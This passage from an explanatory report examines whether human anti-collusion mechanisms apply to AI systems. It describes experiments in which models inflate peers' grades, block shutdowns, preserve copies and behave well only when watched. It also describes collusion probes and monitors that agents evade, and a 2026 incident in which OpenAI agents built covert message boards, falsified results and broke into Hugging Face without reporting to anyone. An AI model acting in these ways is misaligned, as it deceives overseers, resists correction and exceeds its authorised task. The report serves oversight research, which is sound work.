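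Differences between models also seem to help when one trains another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller models that had already been trained on the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent, exceeding the smaller models' 79.2 per cent. The gains were largest on tasks where the two models initially made different mistakes.

Models may be even more lenient towards their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated actions as safer and more correct when the actions appeared to be their own than when identical actions were presented neutrally. The effect was strongest when a model had just produced the action. This matters because many coding agents review their own changes. Giving the review to a different model should reduce this bias, but Goel and colleagues' results suggest that some favouritism would remain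 if the new model reasoned similarly.

### Models that protect other models

An overseer can also notice a fault and decide not to report it. In Tirole's model the agent had to bribe the supervisor to keep quiet, but AI models have sometimes covered for each other without being offered anything.

Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes experiments with seven leading models at the University of California, Berkeley and Santa Cruz. Each model had to grade another model's work or manage the server that stored it. If it did the job faithfully, the other model would be shut down. All seven models sometimes prevented this without being instructed to, by inflating grades, interfering with the shutdown or preserving a copy of the other model. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3 Flash stopped the shutdown of a trusted partner in 99.7 per cent of trials.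 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly and refuse the task. A hospital, for example, could respond to an open refusal by assigning another overseer, but it might never discover an inflated grade.

An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models and confirmed that they shielded their peers, especially when the two had worked well together. It did not confirm the size of the effect. Its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points, and the original researchers also got different figures when they reran that model. Google may have changed the model between runs, so a measured rate can go out of date without outsiders noticing.

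The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across the four models tested, the models protected the human about as strongly as they had protected the AI peer. This makes loyalty among AI systems a less likely explanation. The models might have learned a general reluctance to harm a colleague or been playing a familiar role. Either would be less worrying than an alliance of AI systems against people, but the hospital still couldn't use the inflated grades.

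The presence of a peer can also affect how a model reacts to its own shutdown. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, OpenAI's GPT-4o resisted its own shutdown in 1 per cent of trials with no peer in the scenario and 43 per cent with one. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figure rose from 2 to 83 per cent. Of the four models in that experiment, some overrode the shutdown decision, some refused on principle and some complied fully.

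The scenarios themselves may have produced the behaviour. Kahn reports that researchers at Google DeepMind traced many earlier cases of self-preservation to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving a goal, and that the behaviour almost disappeared without such language. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley work, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. But the scenarios did include information about which system the overseer was judging, how well the two had worked together and what a bad grade would lead to. Drexler's design would withhold most of that information from the overseer.

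*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) proposes hiding models' identities from their AI supervisors. This might remove the extra protection for trusted partners, but it would probably not be enough alone, because the models also protected humans and peers with whom they had a bad relationship. It may be more important to keep the overseer from knowing that a low grade will get somebody shut down or fired.

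### Systems that behave differently when watched

Some models in the Berkeley experiments graded their peers accurately when they believed humans were watching and inflated the grades when they believed nobody was. An AI system that can tell when it is being checked can pass the check and misbehave the rest of the time, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did with emissions tests.

Test awareness also makes good results hard to interpret. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* compared five sizes of Qwen3.5 model and found that the larger ones generally protected their peers less. The larger models may have learned more from their safety training, or they may have been better at recognising an artificial scenario, a possibility the replication acknowledges. Both explanations fit the test scores, but they predict very different behaviour after testing.

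Training can change the form of misconduct without reducing the total. The replication tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of training. The combined rate of four kinds of misconduct hardly changed, from 16.3 per cent in the first stage to 15.1 in the last. The rate of copying the other model to safety fell from 9.1 to 2.8 per cent, while the rate of behaving well only when observed rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer who had tested only for copying would have concluded that the training was working. This result from one small model may not hold for others.

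### Reading the systems' reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so an overseer can check the reasoning as well as the result. In the Berkeley experiments, the researchers told the models that nobody would monitor their scratch pad. Several models wrote openly in it about the choice between reporting accurately and protecting a partner. Song recommends that companies monitor this reasoning.

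The replication supports her, at least for one model. When Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its written reasoning acknowledged a conflict with the instructions and gave a justification for going ahead in 99 per cent of cases. A monitor that read this reasoning would have had plenty of warning. However, the figure covers only misconduct. A model that considers breaking a rule and then obeys it may write much the same thing, so the figure does not show how many false alarms such a monitor would raise. The researchers also relied on another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to classify the reasoning.

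Longer reasoning improved the behaviour of some models but not others. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 protected their peers less when they reasoned for longer, while Gemini 3 Flash protected its peers more.

Models might also be less candid if they knew someone was reading their reasoning. That reasoning does not always explain a model's behaviour. In the pricing experiments, the small DeepSeek model's reasoning was a poor guide to what it did.

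### Detectors that look inside the model

A monitor that reads only messages can miss an agreement that the agents never mention in public. Some researchers therefore use probes, small classifiers that look for signs of misconduct in a model's internal activity. Earlier studies reported that probes could tell colluding AI agents from honest ones almost perfectly. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that the probes were mostly detecting something other than collusion.

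In Mohsin and Rahman's main experiment, groups of three to eight agents discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted. Some agents had secret instructions to push the group towards the option the evidence did not support. In the earlier studies, every colluder had received such an instruction and no honest agent had, so a probe could do well just by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused to follow it.

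They scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen colluder above a randomly chosen honest agent, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. An existing type of probe scored 0.46 when the honest agents were refusers. Their version of another published detector flagged 88 per cent of colluders and 85 per cent of refusers. They also trained a probe on data that included refusers. It scored 1.00, but its score fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing. When they repeated the experiment with other models and with a code-review task, the score fell only to between 0.75 and 0.80.

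The timing of the test can be just as misleading. A trivial rule that flagged any group with a vote for the wrong option scored 0.99 after the vote but detected nothing before it, when a warning would have been useful.

Monitors that read the public discussion were also poor at detecting collusion. In 57 per cent of attempts to collude, no colluder argued for the wrong option in public before the vote. Even a monitor that knew every agent's public position in every round caught only 5 per cent of attempts when limited to one false alarm per 100 honest groups. Most of the attempts that left no public trace failed, so the danger was smaller than it appears from these figures.

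Mohsin and Rahman did find some trace of the agents' own decisions. They gave agents identical instructions, let each choose whether to collude, and trained a probe to distinguish those that did from those that didn't. This probe still scored 0.73 with the instruction removed. Its best version caught 45 per cent of attempts with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, which may be too weak for practical use. If one group in 1,000 colludes, a company that runs 100,000 groups would catch 45 of the 100 colluding groups and falsely accuse about 1,000 honest ones.

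In another test, the researchers trained a collusive goal into some of the agents without mentioning it in any instruction. Their earlier probe separated these agents from honest ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.995. But at the alarm threshold set for the original task, it also flagged 21 to 28 per cent of the honest groups. Anyone using the probe would have to reset the threshold for each new kind of work.

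When the agents were told that a monitor was reading their messages and internal activity, the share of collusion attempts caught fell from 87 to 71 per cent. It fell to 55 per cent when the colluders were also told to avoid detection. Resetting the threshold reversed much of this drop. Agents trained to defeat the probe might be harder to catch, but the researchers did not test any.

Nearly all of this collusion began with an instruction or deliberate training. When Mohsin and Rahman tested their probe on another team's examples of collusion that had arisen without instruction or deliberate training, it did no better than chance. A simple program that counted words scored 0.89 because those agents had discussed their plans openly. An overseer would therefore benefit from reading both the agents' messages and their internal activity. Reading internal activity requires access to the inside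 of every agent, which companies that sell their models as an online service do not normally give to customers or rivals.

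## Observations from deployed AI systems and from the AI industry

In July 2026, more than a thousand AI agents at OpenAI found a way to contact each other during a test that should have kept them apart, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company. The test was not designed to study collusion, so the agents were not acting out a scenario about it, unlike the AIs in many of the experiments on AI overseers.

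### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents that attacked it were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can break into a program through a particular security flaw. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see how capable the models were, and ran each agent in a separate environment with no direct internet access. The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigation covered the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions, including the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked.

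Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The test's creators estimate that the intended flaw cannot be used to break into 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. OpenAI says in its technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed that other agents were using the same internal software store. On 8 July, one of them left a request for ideas there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

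The agents soon had a cheat that worked on every task. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary for Redwood Research, says it took them less than four hours. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would examine their records and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Hundreds of them spent days trying to fool this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set one up, and the agents could simply have handed in the answers.

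Some of the agents hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about the scoring. On 11 July, one agent found a way to make the company's servers reveal private information, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. They then took control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

### Agents that put the group first

In the economic models of collusion, each party cooperates because it expects to gain. METR had its AI tools examine 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, and most seemed to have this kind of motive. Of the 100, 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, which would help them as well as the others, while only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

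Other agents gave up their own chances to help the rest. A few coordinators handed out work, and some of the agents under them looked for agents with little computing budget left. They asked these agents to run experiments that might end their own runs but would give the rest useful information about the scorer. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, then went ahead after others urged it to. It reasoned "Sacrifice rational" because its own prospects were already poor.

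Many of these sacrifices were smaller than they look, because the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own results by seeing a forbidden answer. Even so, METR did not notice agents free-riding on the work of others, and it found very few explicit trades. A reward for defecting would presumably affect agents like these less than it would affect a cartel of firms that each care only about their own profit.

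### Objections, but no reports

Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this seldom stopped them. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. One explained, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

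METR describes one agent that recognised the attack on Hugging Face as malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using its stolen access but avoided restarting or deleting any of the company's machines. In a third case, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset through someone else's account and asked the group for consent. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the agent that proposed it obeyed. The agent that vetoed the email apparently had the same name as the one that found the way into Hugging Face's servers, so an agent that objected to deceiving a person may have been willing to break into a company.

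No agent told a human, and a search of all the records found only three to six that considered alerting someone outside the group. Some thought that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. A few took their concerns to the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

If 1,200 agents decided independently and each had even a 0.25 per cent chance of reporting, there would be only a 5 per cent chance that none of them reported. The absence of reports therefore suggests that each agent was extremely unlikely to report, that the agents did not decide independently, or both. In any of these cases, a developer counting on one of the agents to report would not have been warned.

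However, OpenAI had not asked these agents to watch each other. The AI critics Drexler proposes would have the job of finding fault and an easy way to report it. The case is good evidence that agents may not monitor each other without being asked, but it does not show how they would behave if a developer assigned them that role and rewarded it.

### One developer's agents

About 95 per cent of the 700 agents in the attack ran on a single model, which OpenAI used only for research. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. Most of the attackers were therefore copies of one model, and they had the similar histories and open communication that Drexler warns against.

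OpenAI's account of the training helps to explain why the agents cooperated so readily. The company had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents through an official communication tool. In rare cases, agents also learned to leave each other messages in places not meant for messages, and training rewarded them for this. OpenAI later reviewed one training run and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as passing on data that other agents were not supposed to have, had increased sharply. So the agents had probably learned to treat unfamiliar agents as teammates before the July test began.

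Starting each agent afresh, as Drexler recommends, did not stop the agents from passing on what they knew, because they could write where later agents could read. The agent that set up the main message board handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer became one of the main coordinators. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the software store and used it to regain administrator access there.

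The case is much weaker evidence about agents from different companies, because all the agents on this message board came from OpenAI. METR also mentions reports of improvised message boards among other developers' agents.

It is also only one case, and the conditions were unusual. The agents had impossible tasks, reduced safeguards and, in some cases, enough computing budget to run for days. OpenAI later created a test in which the instructions and software it uses in its products could make models more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. The records don't show how typical these agents were. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, and METR studied only those that used the message board.

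The agents were also trying to pass a test, not to escape human control. At least 96 records contained falsified command results, but METR found that the agents were nearly always trying to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people. Yudkowsky's argument concerns systems that share an interest in defeating their overseers. These agents showed little sign of such an interest, but they didn't need one to do serious harm together. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

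### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It had cut the agents off by 13 July, about two days after they first got into its servers. On 16 July it disclosed the break-in and said that an autonomous AI system was responsible. It did not know whose system it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

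On 19 July, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity in the company's own systems. Investigators connected the activity with Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the agents had first broken in, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. By then the attack had been over for a week. Most of the agents taking part had dropped out early on 12 July, when many agents stopped running at once for reasons that METR could not establish.

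OpenAI could have intervened much earlier, but it failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the software store to communicate. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

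On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the store, investigators found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI replaced the store, closed the gaps it knew about and allowed cybersecurity tests to resume on 7 July. A new message board appeared the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the agents' communication was.

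OpenAI's monitoring identified both the test and the message board two weeks before the attack. As in Gujarat, the failure was in the response to the warnings, although OpenAI's staff underestimated them rather than distrusting them.

OpenAI has since changed its procedure and now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes of an urgent alarm. However, the people who have to stop an experiment still work for the company that wants its results.

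### AI systems that caught other AI systems

The response to the attack is also one of the best counter-examples to the idea that AI overseers will cover for other AI systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face says that it detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. SecurityBrief UK reports that the company uses language models to pick out what matters in its security data, and that related signals from this system revealed the break-in. AI agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what had happened and which passwords and keys the intruders had touched.

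Hugging Face's monitors had several advantages over the models in the Berkeley experiments. They were looking for intruders rather than evaluating a peer model, nobody had told them that their report would get another model shut down, and the company that ran them was the victim. Brin hopes AI rivals will restrain each other in this way. But the monitors raised the alarm only after the agents had got in, and people still had to decide how to respond.

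OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also says that, in early tests, a separate AI reviewer that checks risky actions before an agent carries them out would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Both claims are plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

They also come from the company that failed to stop the attack, and METR did not check them. OpenAI had improved its searches with hindsight, and it does not say how many false alarms the monitors would have raised on the many harmless runs. An alarm would not have been enough if the staff had responded as they did in June.

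The records in METR's investigation were so long that the investigators had to let AI agents read most of them. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, its analysis did not make clear that an attacker was being deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. A second analyst suggested that the first may have exaggerated the problem, partly because the attacker had the other agents' approval.

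METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out. The simpler explanation for the model's leniency is poor judgment, which was also common in the rest of its work. Researchers have found similar leniency when AI judges grade models similar to themselves. The AI analysts let the investigators cover more material than they otherwise could have in their six days at OpenAI. A model from another developer might have been a safer choice, though it probably would not have been independent.

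### Rivalry between developers

OpenAI's customers had better protection than Hugging Face did. OpenAI sells its models with filters for dangerous requests, instructions to stay within bounds and, for some uses, the AI reviewer. The research model had few of these safeguards and no customers to demand them. Competition gives a developer a reason to make its products reliable, but much less reason to protect outsiders from experiments its customers never see.

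Customers may reward the wrong things even when they can see the product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions when training the model. This resembles El and Zou's experiment, in which models learned from what pleased an audience.

The withdrawal counts in favour of competition. Users complained and mocked the model in public, and OpenAI reversed the update within days. But people noticed this flattery because it was so crude. Users might be happy with a model that agreed with them slightly too often, and might leave a rival that told them the truth.

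Competition can also weaken a developer's commitment to safety. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but in February 2026 it made pausing depend on whether it had a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful developer that pauses alone may let a less careful one overtake it. If every developer reasons this way, however, none will pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

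The developers are like the buyer and seller who both cheat because neither can trust the other. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for companies to coordinate the pace of development. This suggests that they saw competition as part of the problem, although leading companies might also benefit from an agreement that made it harder for others to catch up. Such an agreement would have the same structure as a cartel. Whether it harmed or protected the public would depend on its terms and on who checked that the companies followed them.

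Some developers have nevertheless held back on their own. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model by 25 July, and in September it shelved the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after safety tests. These decisions cost money and gave rivals an opening, so they are evidence that competition does not always override caution. It is harder to say what caused them, and only some of the possible causes are market pressures. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had reason to fear lawsuits, regulation and the loss of customers, and its managers may also have been worried about safety.

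### Outside inspection

METR, an outside group, inspected OpenAI unusually closely for a leading developer. Three investigators spent six days there over three visits, spoke with nine researchers in some depth and received the agents' unredacted reasoning. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more data.

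OpenAI still controlled much of the process. It chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR could say whether the cuts mattered, and it stated that, except where noted in the report, nothing important to its conclusions had been removed. OpenAI and METR agreed not to cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or whether the planned remedies would work. The investigators could not run the research model themselves because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

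METR also acknowledged a pressure similar to the one on Gujarat's auditors. It depends on good relations with the companies it studies, and it knew that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. METR says this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but that it stands by its conclusions. Refusing payment removes one source of influence, but the company still decides whether an inspector can return.

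The Decoder reports that METR would like much broader investigations after serious incidents. Investigators would trace the misconduct to particular training runs, find out whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and judge whether the company's remedies address the cause. This could take weeks or months and would require deep access. At OpenAI, METR could answer questions about what the agents did, but its remit did not include the causes in training or the remedies.

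Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators might see a warning like the one of 27 June when it happens, instead of reading about it two months later. Their value will depend on whether they can publish what they find and whether the company can remove them.

Governments have so far done little to settle those questions. The White House accord that leading American developers signed in September 2026 provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary. Illinois has passed a law on audits of AI developers, but the audits do not begin until 2028. The European Union has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

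A fine of that size could deter even a large company if it expected to be caught. But a regulator that relies on developers' documents can learn only what the developers have recorded and understood. In early July, OpenAI's leaders did not yet know what the message board meant.

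## Whether the human mechanisms would work on AI systems

The AI Act's fines fall on companies, which own assets and keep the same legal identity for years. An AI agent usually owns nothing, and its operator can copy, alter or delete it within minutes. Monitoring and competition restrain people partly because of features such as having a single body and a career to lose. AI systems lack some of these features, but they have others that would make them much easier to inspect.

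### What the mechanisms take for granted

Penalties that depend on reputation are weaker for an AI agent because it can easily return under a new identity, unlike a doctor who has lost her licence. Suppose an agent can gain 10 by cheating and would lose a reputation worth 90 if caught. As with the clerk in the deterrence model, a one-in-ten chance of detection is enough to deter it. But if its operator can restart it under a new name for 2, and customers trust the new name just as much, the penalty falls to 2 and the chance of detection has to be at least 83 per cent.

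Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer that responds to a penalty on "Model A" by changing 1 per cent of it and releasing "Model A.1". There is no accepted standard for how much a model must change before it counts as a new one.

A penalty also has to take away something the agent values. People already want money, freedom and respect, but an AI agent may have no use for these outside its task. The simplest answer is to punish the owner, as employers often have to pay for harm their employees do at work. This gives owners a reason to supervise their agents, whatever the agents want. But it works only if owners know what their agents are doing, and OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Salib and Goldstein expect laws aimed at human owners to fail once AI systems can operate without human oversight.

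People are also roughly equal in power. Thomas Hobbes observed in 1651 that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with help from others. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to obey. A capable AI system might need far fewer human allies, because it could run thousands of copies of itself, and copies that shared its goals would cooperate without bribes or threats.

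Differences in upbringing and training help human overseers notice each other's mistakes. AI models from different companies have less of this advantage, since they often make the same mistakes.

Norms also matter, because many people would not steal even if they were sure of getting away with it, and auditors can concentrate on the rest. Training can give AI systems similar norms, though not reliably. GPT-5.4 obeyed a written ban on collusion in the pricing game, but many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face noted that the attack was outside their task and carried on. Salib and Goldstein mention a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to train AI systems to be motivated to obey the law. Salib and Goldstein's own scheme relies on lawsuits and lost money instead, but developers and lawmakers could combine the two approaches.

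### What makes AI systems easier to govern

A cartel can meet in a hotel room and leave no record, but the operator of an AI agent can record every message it sends, every purchase it makes and every change to its memory. Such records might have given the auditors in Java the evidence they almost always lacked. Someone who understands the records still has to read them, and METR's investigators needed AI systems to get through the records of the Hugging Face attack. Idowu and colleagues also warn that language models can hide messages in ordinary text.

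An operator can also restore an AI agent to an earlier state, change one detail and watch what it does, whereas nobody can rerun a year of a company's history to see whether its managers would fix prices again. If 3,000 such runs produce no misconduct, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the rate in that situation is below about one in 1,000. This result is only weak evidence about other situations, and it holds only if the agent behaves the same way in a test as it does at work.

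Memory is also easier to control in AI systems than in people. When human auditors rotate, as Olken suggested, each new one has to learn the job. An AI overseer can keep its skills and start each inspection with no memory of past favours. This only works if the operator also controls where agents can leave notes, as the message boards at OpenAI showed.

Retraining is the most powerful of these tools because it can change what an AI agent tends to do, whereas a fine changes what a clerk gains by stealing. A developer can also give the corrected version to every user at once, which no ministry can do with its officials. But a developer that doesn't know what caused the misconduct may only teach the agent to hide it, as may have happened with the small OLMo model.

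Retraining could also provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. An AI system with goals of its own can't achieve them if a developer replaces them, so Salib and Goldstein expect it to resist reprogramming as strongly as shutdown. A developer can retrain a weak system despite its resistance, but a stronger one would have a reason to conceal its goals or escape.

### Anti-cartel measures for AI agents

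In January 2026, Idowu and colleagues worked out how five kinds of measures that people use against collusion might apply to AI agents. The table gives examples and one difficulty for each.

| Measure | How it might apply to AI agents | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Lower rewards in training, loss of tools, exclusion from a market | The operator brings back a slightly altered agent |
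| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first agent to confess, bounties for reporting others | Agents make false reports |
| Monitoring and auditing | Full records, AI overseers, random audits | Agents learn what the overseer looks for |
| Market design | Secret bids, limited information, a changing mix of agents | The limits also hinder useful cooperation |
| Governance | Separate teams to build and check agents, gradual release, an off switch | There are too many decisions for people to review |

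Some of these mechanisms need little adaptation. Sealed bids let a cartel member undercut the others before they can react, whereas in an open auction the others would see the competing bid at once. A platform could likewise hide AI agents' bids from each other.

Platforms could also keep bringing in new agents. Idowu and colleagues describe how three French mobile phone companies avoided launching low-cost brands until a fourth company, Free Mobile, entered the market in 2012. All three then launched one. They also cite a 2025 study by Jussi Keppo and colleagues in which using more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion among language models. Mixing models from different developers looked less promising in the Cournot experiments.

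The threat of a price war helps keep cartels together. In 2023, Banerjee proposed a scheme to remove that threat. The platform promises to compensate the first seller to cut its price for lost revenue, but only if the others retaliate with cuts of their own. Since retaliation no longer hurts the first seller, each seller has a reason to cut its price before the others do. In theory, prices fall to the competitive level and the platform never has to pay. But agents might learn to take turns breaking the agreement and collecting the money.

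Responsibility may be harder to assign for AI systems than for people. After two Australian waste companies fixed prices, a court fined the companies and banned their former chief executives from managing corporations for five years. If two AI agents fix prices, the cause may lie in the original model, in later training by another company, in the operator's instructions or in the agents' interaction. Idowu and colleagues think penalties could then be arbitrary. A rule that made the operator pay regardless of fault would avoid much of this problem, though it might punish a careful operator for a defect it could not have found.

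Collusion is also hard to tell from useful cooperation, or from no cooperation at all. Suppose the doctor's two advisers stop recommending a drug on the same day. They might have made a secret deal, or both read a new study about its side effects. The hospital could replay the day with the advisers unable to communicate. If they still agreed, they had not needed to exchange messages, but they might still be colluding tacitly because each expected the other to reason as it did. The hospital would also have to check the medical evidence.

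The measures can also interfere with each other. An agent that can't send messages freely may be unable to report a conspiracy, and tight controls can scatter the evidence among many separate systems. Idowu and colleagues call their work conceptual, and only a few of these measures, such as fines, have been tested on AI agents, even in small experiments.

### Whether economics supports fears of a takeover

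The officials, auditors and mechanics in the field studies were not vastly more intelligent than the people they served. In 2019, Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, described a future in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take back control. Robin Hanson replied that this was an agency problem, a kind of problem economists had studied for decades. Economists use the term "agency rent" for the extra benefit an agent can extract because its principal can't fully observe or control its work. A patient may pay for an operation she doesn't need because the surgeon knows more than she does, but she doesn't usually lose everything she owns. Hanson considered the economic literature strong evidence against rents large enough to be catastrophic.

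Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined this argument in *What Can the Principal-Agent Literature Tell Us about AI Risk?* (2020) and concluded that the literature gives little evidence either way. They pointed out that Christiano's scenario doesn't require huge rents. AI systems might take only a little extra from each job and still leave each customer better off. If the systems did most of the world's work and kept investing what they earned, they could still come to have more influence over the future than people do, a kind of loss that models of a single contract don't measure.

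In the older scenario of a sudden takeover, the main danger is that the AI system does something its principal never considered. Economic models usually assume that the principal knows what the agent could do, even if she can't see what it does. A doctor can use a contract that rewards an AI adviser for honest advice and penalizes it for slanted advice, but that contract won't stop the adviser from copying itself to another computer if nobody thought this was possible. Carlier and Davidson also noted that the models rarely include agents far more capable than their principals, and usually assume that courts can enforce the contract and that agents work for pay.

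Hanson's argument is a good reply to the claim that hiring a cleverer agent must end in disaster. But patients are safe with surgeons partly because surgeons could lose their licences, be reported by colleagues or be taken to court. How reassuring economics is about AI therefore depends on whether similar restraints can work on AI systems, and several proposals try to supply them.

### Registered identities

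In his WIRED essay, David Brin proposes to give AI systems the lasting identity they lack. To be trusted by people, a highly capable AI would have to keep a "Soul Kernel" in a specific piece of hardware. It could do most of its work elsewhere, but customers and rival AI systems could contact that hardware to confirm which system they were dealing with. A less capable AI would need a registered one to vouch for it. An AI that lost its kernel, for example through a court case, would have to find another trusted host or return in a visibly better version.

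Brin insists on hardware because AI systems may learn to forge any identity that consists only of a code. Even a blockchain, a shared record meant to be very hard to alter, looks secure only under theories that AI systems might come to understand better than people do.

The more serious problem is that knowing which system did something doesn't ensure that independent rivals exist to restrain it. A company could put 100 copies of one model on 100 computers and register them all. Each would have its own kernel, but they might have the same goals and blind spots. Brin wants a limited number of AI individuals of roughly equal strength, so somebody would have to control how many the company could register and how much computing power each could use. That may require a central agency, which Brin is wary of relying on.

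He hopes instead that people, institutions and friendly AI systems will refuse to deal with unregistered systems, and that this will spread faster than legislation. The New York case is a reason for caution, because garages had to be lenient to keep drivers' business. Customers might likewise choose a cheap unregistered agent if the harm fell on someone else. Refusal could still work if it came from businesses that most agents need, such as banks and companies that rent out computing power.

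Registration could also help even if it didn't achieve everything Brin wants. If each new identity required a deposit of 88, the agent that could restart under a new name for 2 would again face a penalty of 90. A one-in-ten chance of detection would then be enough to deter its operator.

Permanent names also help conspirators recognise each other. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving agents temporary names so that they can't form lasting partnerships. A platform could combine permanent and temporary names by showing each agent's real identity to the overseer and only a temporary name to other agents. Agents would then depend more on the overseer, because they could no longer avoid a known cheat on their own.

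### Rights to trade, own and sue

Salib and Goldstein want to give AI systems something to lose. Their argument begins with a game in which all humans are one player and all AI systems are the other. Humans can attack by switching the systems off, retraining them or taking total control of them. AI systems can attack by permanently taking power away from humans. In the table, the AI systems' payoff comes first.

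| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order follows from Salib and Goldstein's assumptions that attacking is better than being attacked and that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. So both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000, like the buyer and seller who both cheat. Developers have a further reason to switch a system off, because they get the benefit of a better replacement while everyone shares the risk of a conflict.

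A peace treaty would not solve this, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. A right not to be deleted might help, but only under narrow conditions. Suppose this right guarantees AI systems a payoff of 1,500 when they obey and humans exploit them, which leaves humans with 3,500. The systems then do better by obeying than by going to war, which would give them 1,000, and humans still do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the systems alone. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such bargain is possible, because the systems need more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting them. AI systems might also expect humans to break their word, because keeping it would reduce humans' payoff.

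Trade is different because both sides gain from it. If each side gains 3 from every exchange under the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, after 1,667 exchanges each has more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Courts can enforce these small contracts even though they couldn't enforce a treaty. Peace also depends on neither side knowing which exchange will be the last, since a side that knew trade was about to end would have less reason not to attack.

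This part of the argument depends heavily on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, or valuing later gains less than immediate ones, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. With their numbers, it could also make attacking the better choice. If each side values a gain in the next round at δ times the same gain now, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds the 5,000 from attacking only if δ is above 0.9994. A side that expected more than a 0.06 per cent chance per round of trade breaking down would do better to attack. Larger gains make peace much easier to sustain. If each exchange were worth 300, δ would only need to be above 0.94.

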